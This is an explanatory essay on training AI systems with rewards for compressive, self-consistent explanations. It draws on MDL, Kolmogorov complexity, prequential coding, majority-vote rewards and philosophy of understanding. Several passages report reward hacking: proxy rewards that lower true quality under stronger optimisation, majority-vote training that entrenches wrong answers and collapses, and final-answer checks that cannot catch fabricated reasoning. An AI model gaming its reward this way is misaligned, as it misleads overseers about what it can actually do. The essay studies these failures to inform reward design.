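# Rewarding Compressive, Self-Consistent Explanations as a Proxy for Understanding in Machine Learning

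## What the proposal says and the terms it needs

Rewarding compressive, self-consistent explanations is a proposed way to train AI systems without labelled answers. A system earns reward when its explanations of some data agree with one another and allow the data to be described more briefly. The hope is that this training leads to understanding, provisionally defined as the ability to derive results, make predictions and answer what-if questions about a subject from a grasp of its structure.

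An explanation here is any statement, program or model that a system offers to account for data and that can be used to make predictions. Newton's law of gravity and a five-line program that reproduces a table of measurements both qualify. "Objects fall because it is in their nature to fall" hardly qualifies, because we can't use it to predict how fast they fall.

People want such a method because reference answers are becoming scarce. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and coding to training in which a program compares the model's output with a reference answer, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. Paying people to supply reference answers becomes prohibitively expensive as training grows, and reliable answers become hard to get once models match or surpass experts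 in a field. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, give much the same reason for their label-free method.

More labels would not solve every problem, though, because an answer key lists only results. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer cannot distinguish a rigorous deduction from a guess preceded by fabricated reasoning. If the aim is understanding, even a complete key omits the reasoning that matters, so rewarding the explanation itself starts to look attractive.

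### Rewards, policies and samples

A reward is a number that scores one output of a system. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust a system to raise its average reward.

For a language model the input $x$ is a prompt and the output $y$ is a text. The model's policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each possible output for that prompt; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, often billions of them. A sample is one random draw from those probabilities, which is why a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Training repeats a short loop: draw several samples, compute the reward of each, and nudge $\theta$ so that the high-scoring ones become more probable. In symbols, the loop seeks

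$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right],$$

the highest expected reward $r$ over the policy's own samples. The loop has no access to anything that $r$ leaves out. Nor can it reinforce an explanation that never turns up among the samples, so the abilities a model brings to training limit what any reward can draw out of it.

The reward $r$ often comes from outside the system, as a game score, a passed unit test or a human rating. The training program computes an intrinsic reward from the system's own predictions, model or outputs, without needing labelled answers or success at a task. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, credits the term to Singh, Barto and their coworkers, though such systems already existed. He et al. reserve "intrinsic" for rewards that the model generates entirely by itself, such as its confidence or the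 agreement among its answers. They class a reward for predicting unlabelled text as external, because the model's predictions can be checked against the text. The first definition is broader and covers both kinds of reward. The narrower one helps separate the two halves of the proposal, because a compression reward can depend on data that the system did not write, while an agreement reward doesn't need such data.

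### When a proxy parts from its target

Understanding can't be measured directly, so the proposal uses bits and agreement as proxies. A proxy is a quantity that training rewards in place of the thing wanted. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more ordinarily score higher, but if the stakes are high enough, some students will cheat, which raises their scores without improving their understanding.

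*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible outputs, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the scorer favors.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

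This reward looks sound at first because A beats B on both quality and reward, and C rarely appears. Average quality starts at 0.74. Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward outputs. At $\lambda = 20$, most of B's probability has moved to A and average quality has risen to 0.86. At $\lambda = 200$, C has about 69% of the probability and average quality has fallen to 0.55. As $\lambda$ increases further, C's probability approaches 1 and average quality approaches 0.40. The reward function is the same throughout, so someone who checked the system only at $\lambda = 20$ would have reported a success without seeing that further training on the same reward lowers quality.

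Karwowski and colleagues ran the experiment in small artificial worlds (grids, trees, random transition tables), each time with one true reward and ten proxies at varying distances from it. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This pattern is therefore common but not universal, though the percentage should not be applied to language models, because the worlds are tiny and the rewards random. Raising a reward without improving what it stands for is usually called gaming, or reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem by Skalse and others, which shows that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from hacking, whatever the environment and the true reward. A better formula for compression or agreement will therefore not rule out hacking by itself. Much depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward and what other checks are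 in place.

### Code length

Compression needs a unit, and the unit is the bit. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and somebody wants to record 1,000 tosses of it, 900 heads and 100 tails. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 bits. A shorter record is possible because most of the tosses are no surprise. Under a hypothesis $H$ that assigns probabilities to data $D$, the best code has length

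$$L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H).$$

More probable events get shorter codes. If $H$ assigns heads a probability of 0.9, each head takes $-\log_2 0.9$, or 0.152 bits, and each tail takes $-\log_2 0.1$, or 3.32 bits. The 1,000 tosses take about 469 bits. No code can use a fraction of a bit for a single toss, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence as one binary number whose length is within a bit or two of the total.

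Whoever decodes the record also has to know the bias. A thousand tosses determine the bias only to within a percentage point or two, so more precision is no use. About 32 settings are enough, and specifying one of 32 takes 5 bits. The whole description, bias plus record, then takes about 474 bits. The minimum description length (MDL) rule, in the simplest version given in Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum of these two parts, $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$.

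The same sum gives poor scores to some bad explanations. A "hypothesis" that lists all 1,000 tosses leaves nothing to encode afterwards but is itself 1,000 bits long, so it saves nothing. The claim that the coin lands heads 10% of the time gives a total of about 3,005 bits, three times the length with no explanation. "Always heads" gives the first tail a probability of zero, so its code length is infinite.

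The sum does not reward knowing why the coin is biased. Someone who has found a lump of lead under one face can say what would happen if the lead moved to the other side, which someone who has only counted heads cannot do. But both need 469 bits to encode these 1,000 tosses, and the person who found the lead has a longer explanation to write down, which makes their sum larger.

This accounting applies directly to language models. A model that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time assigns a probability to each token, and the code length of the text is the sum of $-\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out. Ordinary language-model training minimises this quantity, up to the choice of logarithm base, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that such training already has maximum compression as its objective.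 The proposal adds the requirement that a system's explanations should themselves do some of the compressing.

The idea of rewarding a machine for compression goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity. His 1990 system earned reward in proportion to its own predictor's errors. This assumed that a predictor with large errors is about to improve, which he later called optimistic. Random noise breaks the assumption because the errors stay large forever. In 1991 he therefore rewarded the predictor's improvement instead, and in 1995 the distance between the system's beliefs before and after an observation. A 1997 version had two modules bet against each other on the results of small programs. By 2008 Schmidhuber had a general form in which the agent stores all the data, keeps trying to compress them, and is rewarded by the number of bits saved (compression progress). The same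 paper describes the compressed version of data as their "simplifying explanation", and the proposal relies on this link between compression and explanation. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, reports that the systems built from 1991 on learned externally rewarded tasks faster with the extra reward, but concedes that all of them only approximated the theory.

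### Self-consistency

The other half of the reward is for self-consistency, which is agreement among the system's outputs. For example, a language model might answer the same arithmetic problem about the sale of eggs ten times, where the correct answer is 18 dollars. If seven samples end in 18, two in 26 and one in 14, the most frequent answer is 18 and the rate of agreement is 0.7. Only the final answers count, so the seven samples may have used different reasoning.

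Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way of choosing an answer that requires no training. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even diverse ones, agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems. The gain was under two points on CommonsenseQA, a test of commonsense knowledge. The method assumes a fixed set of possible answers. Using it on free-form explanations would first require a way to test whether two texts agree, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

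If seven samples instead made the same mistake and answered 26, agreement would still be 0.7, and the count would not reveal the error. This problem became more pressing when Zuo and colleagues turned the vote into a training reward, giving 1 to a sample that matches the majority and 0 to any other. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model went from solving 12.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition, to solving 40.2%. But when the most popular answer is wrong, the reward reinforces it, and its share of the vote grows from round to round, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. According to findings by He and colleagues, rewards of this type first raise accuracy and later cause collapse, in which the model puts nearly all probability on one answer or pattern, right or wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels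 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise ties success to how reliable the model's own votes are.

The simplest variety of self-consistency is agreement across repeated samples. One can also check whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, or whether an explanation matches the behaviour it purports to explain. *Self-CTRL* (2026) takes the last approach and scores a model's explanation of itself by how well an outside simulator (a person or a program) can use it to predict what the model does. Its example is a model that claims to refuse a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy but may be an excellent explanation, because a reader can use it to predict when the model will refuse too much and when too little. This variety is perhaps the most useful for the proposal, since it ties the words of an explanation to something else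 the system does. But it still tests only accuracy about the model, and a model can accurately describe its own mistaken beliefs about the world.

### The decisions a designer has to take

Anyone who wanted to build such a system would have to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. Which kind of understanding the reward is meant to track. The lump of lead under the coin is a reminder that predicting well and knowing what an intervention would do are different achievements.
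2. How to count the bits: which code to use, and how to charge for the length of the explanation itself.
3. Whether to pay for a short description or for compression progress, the fall in code length of a fixed body of data when the system's model is updated.
4. How to keep the system from earning bits cheaply, for instance by choosing data that are easy to compress.
5. Which outputs to compare for agreement, and under what conditions agreement is evidence of truth.
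6. How long to train on agreement, and with what brakes, before collapse sets in.
7. How to combine the two rewards, and what to do about false explanations that are short, consistent and wrong.
8. How to test the result with a sealed audit, meaning test data that the system can neither choose, alter nor train on.

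## Which kind of understanding the reward is meant to track

Most people would agree that someone who has found the lump of lead in a biased coin understands the coin better than someone who has only counted heads, but philosophers disagree about why. The person who found the lead may be able to work out more about the coin from the little they have to remember, or they may understand it better because they know what the bias depends on. A reward measured in bits fits the first explanation much better than the second, so a designer needs to know how much the two explanations differ.

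Neither answer relies on the feeling of having understood. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because bad explanations can also produce that feeling, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that a psychological element does not make understanding subjective, since knowledge involves belief and few people conclude that it is subjective. Henk de Regt later argued that people can have the feeling without understanding, and can understand without having the feeling. The psychologist Frank Keil holds that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A system's report that it understands something is therefore poor evidence that it does, and rewarding such reports would be a mistake.

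### Understanding as compression

Leibniz remarked in 1686 that an extremely complex rule passes for no rule. If laws can be of any complexity, every set of data obeys some law, so calling the data lawful means nothing. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *The Limits of Reason* (2006), turned this remark into a measure. He treats a theory as a computer program that outputs the observations, and he prefers the smallest such program. A short program can compute as many digits of pi as we like. For a random number with a million digits, no program is much shorter than one that contains all the digits and prints them. A theory as long as its data is worthless, because even random data have a theory of that length. Chaitin sums this up as "comprehension is compression", and adds that the simpler our theory of something is, the better we understand it.

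Program size is a property of the theory, though, and may be a poor measure of how well someone who holds the theory understands it. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, deliberately ignores the program's running time, since working out the consequences of simple laws can take a lot of computation. A student could therefore do well by this measure after memorising the shortest possible theory of planetary motion, yet be unable to work out where Mars will be next week.

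*The Computational Beauty of Nature*, The Bactra Review's review of the book of that name, objects that Chaitin's notion of an acceptable description is too restricted. A fair coin shows one way this could matter. Recording 1,000 fair tosses takes about 1,000 bits, whatever anyone knows about the coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair and the tosses independent saves no bits, yet has no pattern left to discover. The number of bits saved depends on how much regularity the data contain, so it can't be used to compare understanding across subjects.

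In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld applies the measure to the person instead of the theory. He starts with students who have just crammed for a logic exam. They may be able to recite a derivation of De Morgan's laws, 20 or 30 steps long, that their teacher cannot recite. The teacher remembers a few basic facts and rules and can rebuild the derivation when it's needed. Wilkenfeld claims that being in the teacher's position is what it means to understand, not merely a result of understanding.

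His definition is comparative. One person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first has a mental representation, plus a process for unpacking it, which meet these conditions:

- The pair can generate more information about the object, of a kind that is useful in the context.
- Some of that information is about which information is relevant.
- The representation is accurate.
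- Its description length is smaller.

He also assumes that the pair does not generate too much falsehood. Otherwise a contradiction would be the perfect theory, since everything follows from it in classical logic. He measures description length with the two-part sum from the MDL rule.

Wilkenfeld's definition makes it possible, at least in principle, to measure how much relevant information someone can produce relative to how much they have to store, though he calls the prospect of quantifying this speculative. A training reward would need to address two of his conditions, usefulness and accuracy, separately. Someone has to decide which information is useful, because counting bits does not settle that. Accuracy is also a separate condition, which Wilkenfeld is willing to drop if it turns out that false theories can give understanding. His definition gives no reason to expect an explanation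 to be accurate because it is short.

The idea that we understand by explaining more with less predates both men's versions. Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in 1989 held that we understand when we unify more information using fewer cognitive resources. They worked with arguments and patterns of argument, so one could count how many conclusions a single pattern yields. Paul Humphreys objected in 1993 with an example from logic. The Sheffer stroke is a single connective, meaning "not both", from which logicians can build "and", "or" and "not". A system based on it is more unified than the usual ones but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most of us would simply memorise the Sheffer system by rote, so it compresses nothing that we could use.

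Wilkenfeld gives a similar answer when he asks whether any compression at all improves understanding. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, one could remember a quick rule for that run and learn the rest by heart, which would save some space but give no insight. He agrees that this is not understanding, but says it would be extremely surprising for a person to encode a proof that way, though it would be "a fine way for a computer". Both replies therefore depend on facts about human memory. They may succeed as a defence of his account, which is about persons, but they don't answer the same objections to a reward for machines. The useless kind of compression may well be easier for a machine than the useful kind, and the machine would still be rewarded for it.

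### Dependence, causes and manipulation

Finnur Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation* (2018), takes the second answer about the coin. He holds that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. They understand it in proportion to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness. Causation is the best-known kind of dependence, but Dellsén allows others, such as a theorem's dependence on an axiom. The model should also cover independence. For the coin, it would show that the bias depends on where the lead is and not on who tosses. Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, so a deliberately simplified model sometimes gives more understanding than a fuller one.

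Scoring a model this way would mean comparing its links with the real ones and counting the errors and omissions. Someone would already have to know the real links, but the proposal is supposed to work without that sort of answer key. Code length has the advantage of needing only the data.

Dellsén also distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding a theory about it. Someone can perfectly understand the phlogiston theory, which is radically false, and gain only a limited understanding of heat. Similarly, a system could fully understand its own mistaken explanations but have only a limited understanding of the phenomenon, and it would probably still score well on a check for self-consistency. In *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, Linnemann and Michels (2026) argue that Dellsén's account overlooks how often scientific understanding involves knowing the limits of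 one's models. They propose a repair that keeps the core of the account.

John Greco and Stephen Grimm treat understanding as knowledge of causes, using "cause" broadly to include other things on which something might depend. Bradford Skow's litmus paper example is a problem for any simple version of this view. Someone can know that the paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it did, since they have no idea how acid turns the paper red. Grimm thinks requiring knowledge of the mechanism sets the standard too high. He argues that I can understand that my eyes are watering because I am chopping onions without knowing anything about how onions cause this. Others say such cases involve some understanding, but not much.

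Wilkenfeld sides with the last group and thinks compression explains the difference in degree. In his example, his six-year-old daughter understands that he is late because a meeting ran long, but his wife can infer much more from the same explanation because she has sat through such meetings. He denies that understanding always requires causes, because mathematics has hardly any. But he accepts that causal claims usually help, since they are general enough to yield further information. He also accepts that the answer to a question about a cause must give a cause.

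In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Wilkenfeld had defended a different account, in which understanding something means having a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. Someone who understands a proof could, for example, correct small mistakes in it or adapt it to a different logic. By 2019 he thought that such abilities usually accompany understanding but do not constitute it. One person might correct mistakes by reciting a memorised repair procedure that is longer than the proof. Another might be so meticulous that they never need to correct anything. The first case matters more for testing machines, because a system could pass a test of error correction by rote.

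In *Compressing Graphs*, Felipe Morales Carbonell (2023) proposes a position between compression and dependence. He models what a person understands as a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links, together with the person's ability to process and manipulate it. The links may stand for causes, logical relations or any other connection between parts of a subject. Such a graph can be compressed. For example, if four points have the links a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d, one can write "all the points are linked, except a to d and b to d". This is one rule and two corrections, much like the hypothesis and remaining data in a two-part code. The saving can be considerable on a large graph.

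The example also shows how compression can damage understanding. Dropping the two corrections makes the description shorter still, but it then links a directly to d. If the links are causal, anyone who uses this shorter version to predict what happens when a changes will expect a direct effect on d that doesn't exist. Morales Carbonell accordingly distinguishes compression that keeps everything from summaries that keep only what matters for some task. He allows that a more compressed graph may serve a task worse than a less compressed one, and that how well the graph is connected may sometimes matter more than its size.

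He also mentions a hypothesis that would bring the two camps closer together. When X causes Y, describing X first and then Y given X may take fewer bits than the reverse order. If this held generally, code length would carry some information about the direction of causation. But this is only a hypothesis, so a designer can't assume that a short code represents that direction correctly.

### Four hard cases for compression

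A table lists how far a dropped ball has fallen, in metres, at every hundredth of a second for ten seconds. If we ignore air resistance, the formula $d = 4.9t^2$ reproduces all 1,000 rows.

A zip program shortens a file largely by replacing repeated strings of characters with references to earlier copies. The zipped table is smaller than the original, and unzipping it restores every digit, but nobody would say that the archive understands falling. A compression theorist can correctly answer that the formula is far shorter than the archive, so the archive ranks far below anyone who knows the formula. But this makes the difference one of degree, and implies that a better zip program understands falling a little more. Wilkenfeld can give a stronger reply, that understanding is generative and has to reach new cases. The archive can't give the distance at twelve seconds because that distance wasn't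 in the table. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the small size of the file secondary to handling new cases.

An uncompressed lookup table correctly answers every question within its range. Chaitin considers it worthless as a theory because it is as long as the data. Wilkenfeld agrees and describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof about the Sheffer system for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. But on this view, memorising something doesn't count against understanding it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, and he still understands multiplication because he can also rebuild the table from addition.

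Compression handles this case best, though with limits. No question within the table's range will distinguish it from the formula. Telling them apart requires looking at how the answers are stored or asking about something outside the range. Compression can also favour the wrong description when data are scarce. Wilkenfeld considers 22 noisy measurements that really come from a quadratic curve. A degree-ten curve takes 11 coefficients to write down. The quadratic takes only 3, but an exact record also needs the error at each of the 22 points, for a total of 25 numbers. He concedes that the degree-ten curve gives more understanding "if we want to understand these data and no other". The quadratic gives more only when the aim is to understand the data's place in the wider world, including future data. A reward would have to include that wider aim explicitly, because rewarding a system only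 for shortening the 22 measurements gives it no incentive to predict the next one.

**The memorised formula.** A student who has memorised $d = 4.9t^2$ has a tiny representation that can generate any number of rows of times and distances. But the student may say that a ball dropped on the Moon falls 19.6 metres in two seconds, when it actually falls about 3.2, because they don't know that 4.9 is half the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. The best reply is to count a wider range of information as useful. Someone who knows where the 4.9 comes from can also answer questions about the Moon, so on Wilkenfeld's comparative account they understand falling better than the student, who still understands it a little. Wilkenfeld can add that the unpacking process must be the person's own, so someone who knows only which button starts a program that makes the predictions does not understand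 much.

The reply works only if the Moon counts as relevant, and the table contains no data from the Moon. On the table alone, the memorised formula is as good as the physicist's account and shorter. Whoever chooses the data for a compression reward therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how deep an explanation has to go to be rewarded.

The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* describes an example it credits to Rosa Cao, in which a stone endlessly produces a constant stream of blood that always follows the same path. After a day or two, an observer can predict the stream perfectly. An artificial agent rewarded for surprise would lose interest, while a human scientist would be more perplexed every day and might spend a lifetime looking for the explanation. Similarly, people have wondered about the night sky for millennia, although it is among the most predictable things we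 see. The post criticizes rewards for surprise and prediction error, but rewards for compression have the same problem, because once the observer has a short description of the stream, there are almost no bits left to save.

A compression theorist should reply that the data to compress should include not just the stream but also the great deal we know about stones, blood and the conservation of matter. The bleeding stone is an exception to all of that knowledge. A description of the world that lists the stone as an exception is longer than one in which the bleeding follows from the rest, so an explanation could shorten the description by removing the exception.

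This reply seems to me only half successful. The exception takes a few dozen words and is stated once, however long the stone goes on bleeding. A true explanation might be much longer, and the MDL rule would then favour keeping the exception and leaving the bleeding unexplained. The balance changes if the data include experiments, such as cutting the stone in half, freezing it and sealing it in a jar. An observer who knows only that the stream is constant needs a separate entry for each result, whereas someone who knows the mechanism may be able to derive them all, in which case compression does favour the explanation. But somebody first has to carry out the experiments, and a system rewarded only for shortening what it has already seen has no reason to.

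### The abilities that count as understanding

The rival accounts agree more about what people who understand can do than about what understanding is. Elgin, de Regt and Wilkenfeld all hold that such people can apply what they grasp to new cases and draw new inferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Grimm adds that they can anticipate how a change in one part of a structure will affect the others, or fail to affect them. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that these abilities are nothing special, because ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. Their objection is about whether understanding needs a psychology of its own, and a designer can accept it without giving up the abilities as a standard. Four of them make the provisional definition of understanding more precise:

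- **Deriving new cases.** The system works out results that it was never given, such as how far the ball falls in twelve seconds, or in two seconds if somebody throws it downwards.
- **Answering what-if questions.** It can say what would change if the ball were on the Moon, and also what would stay the same. Without air, doubling the ball's mass makes no difference to the time it takes to fall.
- **Transfer.** It recognises the same structure in unfamiliar material. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one that they have never seen before, and a system that understands falling should be able to handle a cart rolling down a ramp.
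- **Noticing errors.** It spots that a row giving 91.6 metres at two seconds must be wrong, and it can tell when its own explanation stops applying, as $4.9t^2$ does for a feather in air.

Rote learning can imitate any of these if the questions are known in advance, as the memorised repair procedure imitates error correction. The system therefore has to be tested on questions whose answers it could not have stored. De Regt's work suggests that some of these questions should be qualitative, because he often treats good qualitative predictions made without precise calculation as the mark of understanding. A system that understands falling should be able to say that the ball lands later on the Moon before it computes how much later.

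## How to measure the compression an explanation achieves

Suppose a laboratory has tested 200 mushrooms for poison, and a system explains the results with a rule about the color of the cap and gills. The rule is right about 190 mushrooms and wrong about 10. The MDL rule gives an explanation $E$ of data $D$ the two-part score

$$L(E) + L(D \mid E).$$

Stating the rule takes 30 bits if it is one of about a billion ($2^{30}$) rules on a list everybody agreed on beforehand. The rule includes an exception rate of 5%, so recording each mushroom that obeys it takes $-\log_2 0.95$, or 0.074 bits, and recording each exception takes $-\log_2 0.05$, or 4.32 bits. The 200 results take about 57 bits, for a total of about 87. A lookup table with one yes or no per mushroom takes 200 bits, so the rule saves about 113.

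We can use the same arithmetic to decide when to make a rule more complicated. Adding a clause that removes all ten exceptions shortens the total description only if the clause takes fewer than 57 bits. Naming the exceptions one at a time would take more than that, because picking out one mushroom among 200 takes 7.6 bits and picking out ten takes 76.

The list of rules can also be infinite. Grünwald gives a code that uses about $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for the $k$-th hypothesis on the list, so the thousandth takes about 21 bits. Hypotheses earlier in the list get shorter codes, so the order matters.

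### Predicting first and updating afterwards

The two-part score needs an explanation that someone can write down. What a neural network has learned is spread over its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), and writing them all down takes far too many bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for sending the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, to a receiver who already has the photographs.

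| Code | Length in kilobits |
|---|---|
| No learning, all ten labels equally likely | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, with the weights compressed for storage | over 14,000 |
| Variational, with weights sent at limited precision | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 45.3 |

Judged by the second row, a network that classifies 92.9% of new photographs correctly is a far worse explanation than none. The prequential code in the last row gives a more sensible answer because nobody has to send any weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first few labels with a default code, and both sides train on them. They use the partly trained networks to encode the next labels, train again, and continue to the end. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the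 idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who developed it in 1984. If the $i$-th label had probability $p_i$ just before the receiver learned it, the total for all $N$ labels is

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p_1} + \log_2 \frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{p_N}.$$

A simple predictor can encode the biased coin's tosses without a separate description of the bias, by estimating the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. The estimate starts at one half, so the first toss takes a full bit to encode. After nine heads and a tail, the estimate is 0.83, and encoding another head takes only 0.26 bits. Encoding 900 heads and 100 tails takes about 474 bits in total, whatever their order. The two-part code also took 474 bits, 5 of which described the bias. The predictor's poor early estimates add about as many bits as that description.

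*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the general rule behind this result. For a well-behaved model with $k$ adjustable numbers and $N$ independent observations, suitable codes use about $(k/2)\log_2 N$ more bits than the best-fitting model would. With one adjustable number and 1,000 tosses, the excess is about 5 bits.

The extra bits are called the regret. On a graph of the loss during training, the regret is the area between the curve and its final level (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, 2026). It can be used to estimate how much the network has learned. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a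 correlation of 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test performance.

Prequential coding also avoids rewarding memorization. A large network can learn random labels for its training images perfectly, but it can't predict a random label better than chance before seeing it. Blier and Ollivier tested the variational code on images of handwritten digits with random labels. The code length rose to that of random guessing, and the trained weights contained no information about the labels.

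Which code to use therefore depends on what the explanation is. The two-part code suits a sentence, a formula or a program. The prequential code suits knowledge that exists only as weights, but it scores the learner as a whole and can't tell us whether anything the system said was a good explanation. A designer who wants to reward statements could keep a separate language model frozen as a reader, and measure how well it predicts the data with and without the statement in its prompt. The compression due to the explanation is then

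$$L(D) - L(D \mid E) - L(E).$$

A positive number means that the explanation saves more bits than it costs.

### Kolmogorov complexity

All these lengths depend on the chosen code. The closest thing to a neutral choice is to allow every possible program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops, in some fixed programming language that can express any computation. Chaitin judges theories by this measure of program size.

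No program can compute $K$. Suppose one could, and that it could be extended into a 100,000-bit program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This 100,000-bit program would print a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. Running all the shorter programs to see whether one prints a given string doesn't work either, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

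We can still find an upper bound on the data's complexity, because it is at most the length of any program that prints the data. A designer can therefore tell which of two explanations is shorter, but in general can't tell whether an even shorter one exists. The length of the prequential code is one such bound, and *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) uses it to approximate the joint complexity of the data and the model. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how good the learning algorithm is.

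The choice of programming language seems to make the definition arbitrary. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

A program in $A$ can consist of an interpreter for $B$ followed by the shortest program in $B$ that outputs $x$. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$, so for a very long and complex string the difference is a tiny fraction of the total.

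However, $c$ may be thousands of bits, and only 113 bits separated the mushroom rule from the lookup table. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the shorter of two explanations in one language will also be shorter in another. We can even give any string a one-bit program by changing an ordinary language so that the program "0" prints that string, while a program that starts with "1" runs the rest as usual. Every other program becomes one bit longer, but the new language can still express every computation, so the theorem still holds for it.

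### Who decides what is short

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known version of this problem in 1955. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well. But they predict different colors for emeralds first examined from 2050 on.

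In English, the "grue" hypothesis is longer than the "green" one because "grue" has to be defined with a date, as green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise, "green" has to be defined as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise". The "green" hypothesis is then the longer one. Because $L(D \mid E)$ is the same for both hypotheses, which one achieves more compression depends on the vocabulary.

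Problems like grue also arise in language models. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that solve a problem by breaking it into smaller ones. One kind of model has access to the whole record of earlier work. If an earlier value happens to equal the final answer throughout training, "copy that value" fits every example and is shorter than a rule that solves the problem. Another kind has access only to the current subproblem, so it can't use a rule about the rest of the record. The first kind failed on records only modestly longer than those in training, while the second stayed accurate on much longer ones. Restricting what a rule can mention amounts to choosing a description language, and here that choice determined whether the shortest rule was the right one.

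Measuring an explanation's length by its probability under a language model is another such choice. Suppose a model trained on a lot of text assigns a hypothetical 15 bits to the sentence "goldfish have a three-second memory", because people repeat it so often, and 45 bits to a true but unfamiliar account of goldfish memory. The true account then has to save over 30 more bits on the data than the false one to give a shorter total. A large set of experiments on goldfish would easily make up the difference, but two or three results might not. Familiar falsehoods get short codes because they are common in the training text, whether or not the model would rate them as true when asked.

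A strong reader also makes it harder to distinguish giving an explanation from pointing to one. The phrase "Newton's law of gravity" is enough for a reader who already knows the law. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) counts only the message that the sender has to supply for each case, and excludes the model, tools and background that sender and receiver share. In one of its schemes, the sender tries random seeds (numbers that fix a model's random choices) until one produces an acceptable output, then sends that seed's position in the list. With 1,024 seeds to choose from, this takes 10 bits, plus one bit to say which scheme is in use. The receiver can reconstruct the output from this message even though the message contains no explanation.

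The measurement can still be useful, but its result depends partly on the reader. The designer should fix the choice of reader before the system sees the data, and should probably score each explanation with several readers. If an explanation is short for one reader and long for all the others, its score may depend more on what that reader has memorized than on the explanation.

### Structure and noise

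Even with the language fixed, the total length includes both structure and noise, which matter differently for understanding. The 474 bits for the biased coin are nearly all noise, since they record which tosses came up tails. If the shortest program that prints the first million digits of pi also took 474 bits, all of them would be structure.

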